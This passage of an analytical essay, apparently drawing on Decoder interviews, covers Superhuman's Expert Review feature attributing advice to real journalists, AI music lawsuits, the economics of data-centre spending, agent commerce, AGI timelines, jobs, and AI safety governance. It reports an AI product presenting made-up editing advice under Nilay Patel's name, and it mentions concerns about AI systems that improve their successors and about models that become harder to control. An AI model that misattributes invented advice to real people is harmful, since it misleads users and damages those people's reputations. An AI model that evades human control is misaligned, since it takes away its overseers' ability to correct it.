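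Mehrotra and Patel disagreed mainly over what counts as attribution. Mehrotra said that every suggestion named a specific work and linked to it, and that the panel included a statement that the experts had no relationship with the company. Patel read out one of the edits attributed to him, which advised the user to raise the stakes of a headline with emotional words and cited *The Vergecast*, another podcast he hosts, as its inspiration. He said he had never given such advice in more than fifteen years as an editor, and told Mehrotra, "You just made something up and put my name on it."

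Mehrotra's best reply was that Patel also talks about people on his shows and draws conclusions from their work without asking them, and that journalism would be impossible if the law treated every such reference as a use of someone's name and likeness. Patel answered that when he interprets another person's work, the opinion is clearly his own. Patel's position is stronger because, although Superhuman's disclaimers make it less likely that users believed he had read their drafts, the company used his name to lend authority to advice that he had not given and could not recognise as inspired by him.

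Other AI products do nearly the same thing. In Platformer's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, Casey Newton, another journalist whose name Grammarly used, asks how different the feature was from what every other AI company does. Mehrotra told Patel that the names came straight from popular language models. One difference is that a chatbot usually imitates a particular editor because the user asked it to, whereas Expert Review chose the experts and displayed their names as part of a product Superhuman was selling.

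Mehrotra kept arguing that nobody had been impersonated, but Patel pointed out that Angwin's lawsuit relied on New York and California laws against using people's names commercially without their consent. Mehrotra said that the company believed the claims were without merit, and he left the legal arguments to the court. The complaint alleges damages of more than $5 million, according to FlowingData's *Class action lawsuit for Grammarly* (2026). That amount is the threshold for bringing such a class action in federal court, not an estimate of what Angwin might win. The case went to Judge John Koeltl in New York, according to Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026). No ruling on Mehrotra's defence has been reported.

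Patel told Mehrotra that he had not sued or joined the class action, though he would presumably qualify for it. He asked whether Superhuman had logged every use of his name and could hand over the records, information a plaintiff's lawyer would want. Mehrotra said the company had logs but had not tagged them by name. With a lawsuit pending, he had good reason to say as little as possible, so his vagueness is weaker evidence of bad faith than it would otherwise be. The two also disagreed about whether Superhuman had announced the withdrawal before Angwin sued.

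On the other hand, Patel could say with more authority than most interviewers that the advice was nothing like his own. He also disclosed some of his employer's interests, telling listeners that Vox Media had sued Cohere over copyright and Google over advertising technology. Vox Media's licence with OpenAI does not appear in the transcript.

Mehrotra's model for a fair settlement was YouTube, where he had been chief product officer. The media company Viacom sued YouTube over clips that users had uploaded without permission. YouTube won in the trial court, but it also built Content ID, which recognises copyrighted material in uploads and lets the owner collect the advertising money. Patel called this "a brilliant innovation". He also pointed out that the big platforms had built such systems in response to copyright law, which has always protected music companies but does not protect a person's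 name or face.

### The record labels and AI music

Patel often says that whatever happens to music happens to everything else five years later, and he repeated this in The Verge's *AI is blowing up music. How should the Grammys handle it?* in June 2026. The record labels' dispute with AI companies is further along than most. In June 2024 the RIAA announced that the major labels were suing Suno and Udio, two start-ups whose software makes complete songs from written descriptions. The labels accused them of copying recordings on a huge scale to train systems whose songs would compete with the originals. Suno acknowledged in court that its training data included essentially all music files of reasonable quality on the open internet, and argued that training on them was fair use.

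Mitch Glazier, who now runs the RIAA, has been the labels' main advocate. He was also promoting the NO FAKES Act, a bill to protect people's voices and likenesses from AI copies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The RIAA villain of the Napster era turns it sights on AI* (2024). A law like that would address the gap Patel complained of to Mehrotra. By the time Glazier came on Decoder in November 2026, Patel saw him as being "on the same side as musicians and audiences", according to The Verge's episode notes. That is generous, because although labels and musicians both want payment for recordings, musicians also want a say in the deals and a share of the proceeds.

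Some of the labels have since gone into business with the companies they were suing. Warner settled with both Suno and Udio in November 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl talks Suno, AI, the value of music and more*. Universal also reached a deal with Udio. Suno promised Warner that it would limit downloads and build a new model on licensed music. BMG, a smaller company, signed with Suno in August 2026, but Universal and Sony were still suing Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal*. In September, Suno released the models it had made with Warner. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, who used to run YouTube's business side, told Axios in *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026) that he expects the models to give artists and songwriters a new and growing source of income.

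Sony, by contrast, has filed a second suit in New York over the copying of thousands of recordings, after failing to expand its first, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*. The defendant is very likely Udio, which the labels sued in their original New York case.

These deals show that an AI company can license its training data when it has to. They also suggest that the first to be paid are companies that own enormous catalogues and can afford years of litigation. How much reaches the people who made the recordings is negotiated separately. Michigan Public's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) describes artists' representatives who don't want to stop the technology but want musicians to help set the terms of consent and payment. Independent musicians, who have no major label to bargain for them, have brought their own class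 actions against Suno and Udio.

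## AI spending, jobs and safety

Patel has asked several executives whether AI products can ever earn back what the industry spends on computing. In December 2025, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, gave him a price for one large data centre that was about fifty times Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The executives' answers depend on how capable they think AI will become and whose work it will do, so they also involve predictions about jobs and safety.

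### Krishna's $8 trillion

In The Verge's *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans*, Krishna put the cost of filling a one-gigawatt data centre at about $80 billion. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Companies pursuing AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work) had announced plans for about 100 gigawatts, which would cost $8 trillion. Krishna said there was "no way you're going to get a return on that", because the owners would need roughly $800 billion of profit just to pay the interest. He must have meant $800 billion a year, which is about $107 in profit from each of the 7.5 billion people he counted as potential customers.

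The $800 billion figure assumes an annual interest rate of 10%. At 5%, the interest would be $400 billion. Krishna also treats the whole investment as borrowed, although he told Patel that Microsoft has a huge cash flow to invest, and Google can draw on search revenue that is still growing. Shareholders also expect a return, but a company does not default if it fails to deliver one.

The 100 gigawatts are announced plans, which companies can cancel. Fortune (2025) compared Krishna's figure with a Goldman Sachs estimate that all the world's data centres used around 55 gigawatts. The industry would therefore have to build nearly twice what already existed.

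On the other hand, Krishna left out the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. He said that a data centre's contents must be replaced after five years, but earlier in the interview he had said that only the computing chips wear out that fast and "the other half is useful". If half of the $8 trillion needs replacing every five years, that adds $800 billion a year. The two errors have opposite effects, so his conclusion holds if the companies build most of what they have announced, but not if they build a third of it and pay for much of that from their own profits.

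Spending plans have grown since then. Estimates from 2026 are that about 125 gigawatts of capacity will come online within two to three years, at a total cost of $8 trillion to $12 trillion. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The listing set a record, but at Krishna's price the combined $107.3 billion would be enough to fill about 1.3 gigawatts of capacity.

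Revenue is harder to judge, because customers who use AI heavily do not always find it worth the price. In June 2026 Patel told Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that Amazon had taken down an internal leaderboard because employees were cheating to use more tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. He believed that Uber had also cut back after using up its yearly allowance without seeing any value from it. Suleyman said that some customers had set the wrong budgets and that many people told him every day how much AI had improved their work. Suleyman sells the product, so the reports from buyers are better evidence, but two companies' troubles are weak evidence of total demand.

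Despite his arithmetic, Krishna denied that AI was in a bubble. He expected two or three of perhaps ten competitors to make a lot of money, some lenders to lose money, and other companies to buy the assets cheaply. He compared this to the optical fibre that telecoms companies laid around 2000. Many of the investors lost money, but later internet companies built on the cables. Patel objected that fibre laid decades ago still works, while AI chips are already failing. Krishna replied that buildings, power plants and networking equipment would last, and that operators run the chips hard for speed and accept the high failure rate that results.

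Despite their disagreement over the word "bubble", he and Patel both expect investors to lose money on things that prove useful. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, had already accepted the word in September 2025, when Alex Heath, filling in for Patel as host, asked him about it. Taylor said that AI would transform the economy and that it was also in a bubble in which many people would lose a lot of money.

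### The DoorDash problem

AI companies could earn some of the money they need by letting their assistants shop for people. Patel asks what happens to the businesses that now serve those customers directly. He calls this the DoorDash problem, after the American food-delivery company.

When a customer orders a sandwich through DoorDash's app, DoorDash can earn money beyond the delivery by showing restaurants that have paid for a prominent position, suggesting a dessert and promoting a loyalty scheme. If the customer asks an AI agent to order the sandwich instead, nobody sees the advertisements or the suggested dessert. DoorDash still has to find a courier, but the agent's maker now deals with the customer and can send the next order to a cheaper rival or charge DoorDash a fee for being chosen. MBI Deep Dives' *Solving the "DoorDash Problem"* quotes Patel's definition of the problem, in which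 he says that DoorDash "would just become a commodity provider of sandwiches".

This resembles Google Zero, but a delivery company is harder to replace than a publisher. An AI model that has read an article can often answer a question without sending anyone to the publisher. It can't deliver food, so a delivery company can refuse orders from agents, or charge for them, and still have a service to sell. In 2025, Patel asked Pichai why companies such as Uber and Airbnb would agree to be "abstracted away", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had wondered whether a web built for agents needs to display pages at all.

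Chief executives whose businesses are at risk have mostly sounded calm. The heads of the ride service Lyft, the medical booking site Zocdoc and the odd-jobs marketplace TaskRabbit cited customer loyalty or the complexity of their operations, according to a summary of Decoder's *The DoorDash Problem* (2025). DoorDash's Tony Xu argued similarly in Restaurant Business' *Why DoorDash isn't afraid of AI shopping agents* that his company would be the best at handling the whole job.

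Lyft's complicated operations protect it from an AI company that might want to run its own cars, but they don't keep passengers looking at Lyft's app, which is what Patel is asking about. Loyalty helps only if people tell their AI assistant which service to use. Patel worries that companies like Lyft could become databases competing on price alone, and he doubts that this would be sustainable.

Amazon has been less relaxed, and in 2025 it sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. DoorDash has tried to keep the conversation in its own app by introducing a chatbot in June 2026 that takes a description of what the customer wants to eat (Lozo, 2026, *DoorDash wants you to stop scrolling*). With its own assistant, DoorDash can still choose which restaurants to recommend. But this works only if people are willing to use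 a separate assistant for each service, and a general agent appeals to people because it would make that unnecessary.

### How close AGI is

Krishna has doubts about the spending partly because he puts the odds that the current set of known technologies leads to AGI at "0 to 1 percent". Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, are statistical, and he thinks AGI will require combining them with hard knowledge that people have accumulated over thousands of years. Even with that combination, he would only say "maybe". Patel agreed that LLMs alone would not lead to AGI.

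Krishna's low odds depend on a clear distinction between current and future technology, which he did not draw. Models already look things up in databases and run other software. In June 2026 Suleyman told Patel that combining a neural network with existing tools and stores of knowledge might be enough to improve its performance significantly. If that combination counts as current technology, Krishna's estimate covers much more than chatbots and is much harder to defend.

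Suleyman's views have been moving in the opposite direction from Krishna's. In Patel's *Microsoft AI chief Mustafa Suleyman says conversational AI is the next web browser*, his first appearance as Microsoft's AI chief, in December 2024, he predicted that people would get information by talking to an assistant instead of opening pages. He thought AGI might be possible within two to five generations of hardware, which could take up to ten years, but said the uncertainty was too great for categorical claims.

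By the June 2026 interview, Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, Suleyman was saying that superintelligence was "just around the corner". He argued that models have improved steadily with each tenfold increase in computing power, and that the computing applied to them has grown about a trillionfold in 15 years. Patel raised the doubt behind his April essay, that a computer can check whether a program runs but nobody can test a legal brief that way. Suleyman replied that conversation can't be checked automatically either, yet chatbots had reached human level at it. When Patel asked how he measured that, Suleyman said his daily AI briefing was better than his chief of staff's and that millions of people use chatbots for emotional support. The first example at least compares AI with a person, but the number of users shows only that people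 want the service, not that its advice is good.

At the end, Patel asked Suleyman to define his terms. Suleyman defined AGI as AI that is as good as most people at most things, and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond people at many tasks and discovers new knowledge by itself. He described the singularity as the point at which such a system improves itself without limit, called the idea "a little bit too wacky for my taste" and placed it decades away. A few weeks earlier, Hassabis had told Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Suleyman also said that superintelligence would probably need a couple more big breakthroughs, and that whether LLMs would be enough was an open question. It is hard to see how superintelligence can be just around the corner if it still needs unknown breakthroughs, unless he expects AI to help find them.

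Others think that could happen soon. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, cites OpenAI's prediction that its systems might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he gives his own range as several months to several years. He warns that automated researchers could improve their successors, a process Suleyman had put decades away. Krishna could still be right that AGI needs a new method. But if AI systems built with the current method discover it, that would do little to support his argument about the spending, because today's investment would have paid for the discovery.

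### Jobs and tasks

In December 2025 Krishna expected AI to displace up to 10% of American jobs over the next couple of years, mostly in certain occupations. He attributed some of the layoffs at the time to overhiring during the pandemic. IBM was hiring more graduates because a beginner with AI can do the work of someone much more experienced, and because a company that stops hiring beginners will run out of experts.

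Krishna's evidence was a coding tool that IBM built for itself. He said the 6,000 developers who used it became 45% more productive within four months, while another 30,000 were not yet using it. If the early adopters were keener or had more suitable work, the figure overstates what everyone else would gain. A team that is 45% more productive could do its old work with about 31% fewer people. Krishna said that IBM would build more products instead, because the amount of work is infinite. That may be true of software at a growing company, but a firm that prepares tax returns can't count on demand rising by 45%.

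In February 2026, Suleyman made a bolder forecast, telling the *Financial Times* that most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months". When Patel read this out in June and said it implied that those people would have no jobs within about a year, Suleyman interrupted to say that he had been talking about tasks, which economists distinguish from the jobs they make up. He said that automating routine tasks would leave people more time for judgement and creative work.

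The wording supports Suleyman, but many people had understood him as Patel did. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), for example, took him to mean that AI would completely absorb white-collar jobs. Patel's second objection was better than his first. He argued that if AI does most of a lawyer's tasks by 2027, the practice of law will look totally different whether or not the job title survives, and he asked whether Suleyman still held to that date. Suleyman explained the distinction again but did not answer. His deadline falls between February and August 2027, so the forecast could still prove right or wrong.

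Suleyman also said that, over years or decades, AI would automate more and more "work, tasks, jobs, roles". The interview is therefore less comforting than its published title, which includes the claim that superintelligence "won't take your job". Patel suggested that Suleyman and his peers had softened their language because voters were turning against data centres. Suleyman said his views had not changed and pointed to a book he had published three years earlier, in which he warned about surveillance and concentrated wealth. That is a fair defence of his record on risk, but it doesn't explain why, in June, he so heavily qualified a forecast he had made confidently in February.

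### Suleyman's quarrel with Anthropic

In the June interview, Suleyman was harshest about Anthropic's suggestion that its model, Claude, might be conscious. Anthropic trains Claude with a document it calls a constitution, which describes how the model should behave and what it is. Suleyman objected that the document includes speculation about Claude's welfare, that Claude learns to repeat this speculation in training, and that some of Anthropic's staff then take what it says as a sign of consciousness. He thinks this is dangerous because people need AI they can control, and a superintelligence with ideas about its own suffering would be harder to control.

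Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Claude has well-being or feels anything like satisfaction or discomfort, and it does not claim that Claude is conscious. As a precaution, it says it will interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express about future releases. Suleyman described this as consulting Claude before turning off older versions, which makes it sound closer to a veto than it is.

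He makes a good point about training: if a model has learned from a text about its possible feelings, its reports of feelings are weak evidence that it has any. Denials from a model trained to deny having feelings would be equally weak evidence. His further claim, that models cannot suffer because suffering is inherently biological, is a philosophical position that he mostly asserted rather than argued for. It also doesn't follow from the danger of believing otherwise, since a dangerous belief can still be true. Patel largely agreed with him, though he thought happiness was a better sign of consciousness than suffering.

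Suleyman had been making a version of this case since at least February. Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* interview and gives his principle as superintelligence that serves humanity and does not exceed it. That principle fits poorly with his June definition of superintelligence as AI that dramatically exceeds people at many tasks.

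In June Suleyman still called Anthropic's leaders good people who were open to feedback. His next appearance, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI threats are real*, came out on 17 September, and the rest of its title was blunter about Anthropic, which he thought was adding to the danger. By then Patel thought the argument over AI safety had become the biggest story in technology, and he wanted to know whether the industry should slow down "before it kills us all". The episode notes link to a warning by Suleyman about "model welfare", the idea that AI systems may have interests that deserve protection, so model welfare was presumably still a large part of his complaint. They also link to a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow AI development. Microsoft buys Anthropic's models and is building its own to compete with them, which gives Suleyman a commercial reason to present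 his company as the responsible one.

### Trust in the people in charge

Listeners can't settle such a dispute by deciding whether Suleyman or Amodei seems more sincere. Patel had discussed Altman's honesty with Farrow in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, after Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*. In November, Helen Toner told Patel that "we're in big trouble" if hopes for the future rest on any one person being trustworthy, according to The Verge's episode notes.

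Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, has said that Altman withheld information from OpenAI's directors for years, and that they learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. But he was back within days. On Clearer Thinking, another podcast, she explained why a board like OpenAI's is weak in practice. AI companies think they need enormous amounts of capital for data centres, so investors have a lot of influence. And the more people who must agree to remove a chief executive, the more obvious the misconduct has to be. Replacing Altman would not have been enough, because an honest leader would face the same pressure from investors.

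Toner is a party to the dispute, but her argument holds up even if the board misjudged Altman, as his supporters would say. If four directors could wrongly dismiss the head of a leading AI company, that is another reason not to let safety depend on a few people's judgement. Christiano, who now helps oversee safety at OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion and asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

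Anthropic was supposed to have a better structure. To keep investors from controlling the board alone, it gave the power to choose directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. In an episode released on 21 November 2026, two days after trading began, Patel and Hayden Field discussed whether this structure could survive the stock-market listing. Amodei had said at the opening ceremony that an obsession with safety had been in Anthropic's DNA from the start. Patel thought the size of the listing was not really important.

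But the size matters to Toner's argument because, if $107 billion is enough to fill only 1.3 gigawatts, Anthropic will probably need investors again, and they will be able to ask what its precautions cost. Patel and Field also considered Anthropic's governance in light of Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia that month.

Anthropic also has fewer allies to hold it to its promises from within. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between the company, by then worth about $1 trillion, and the safety movement that helped create it.
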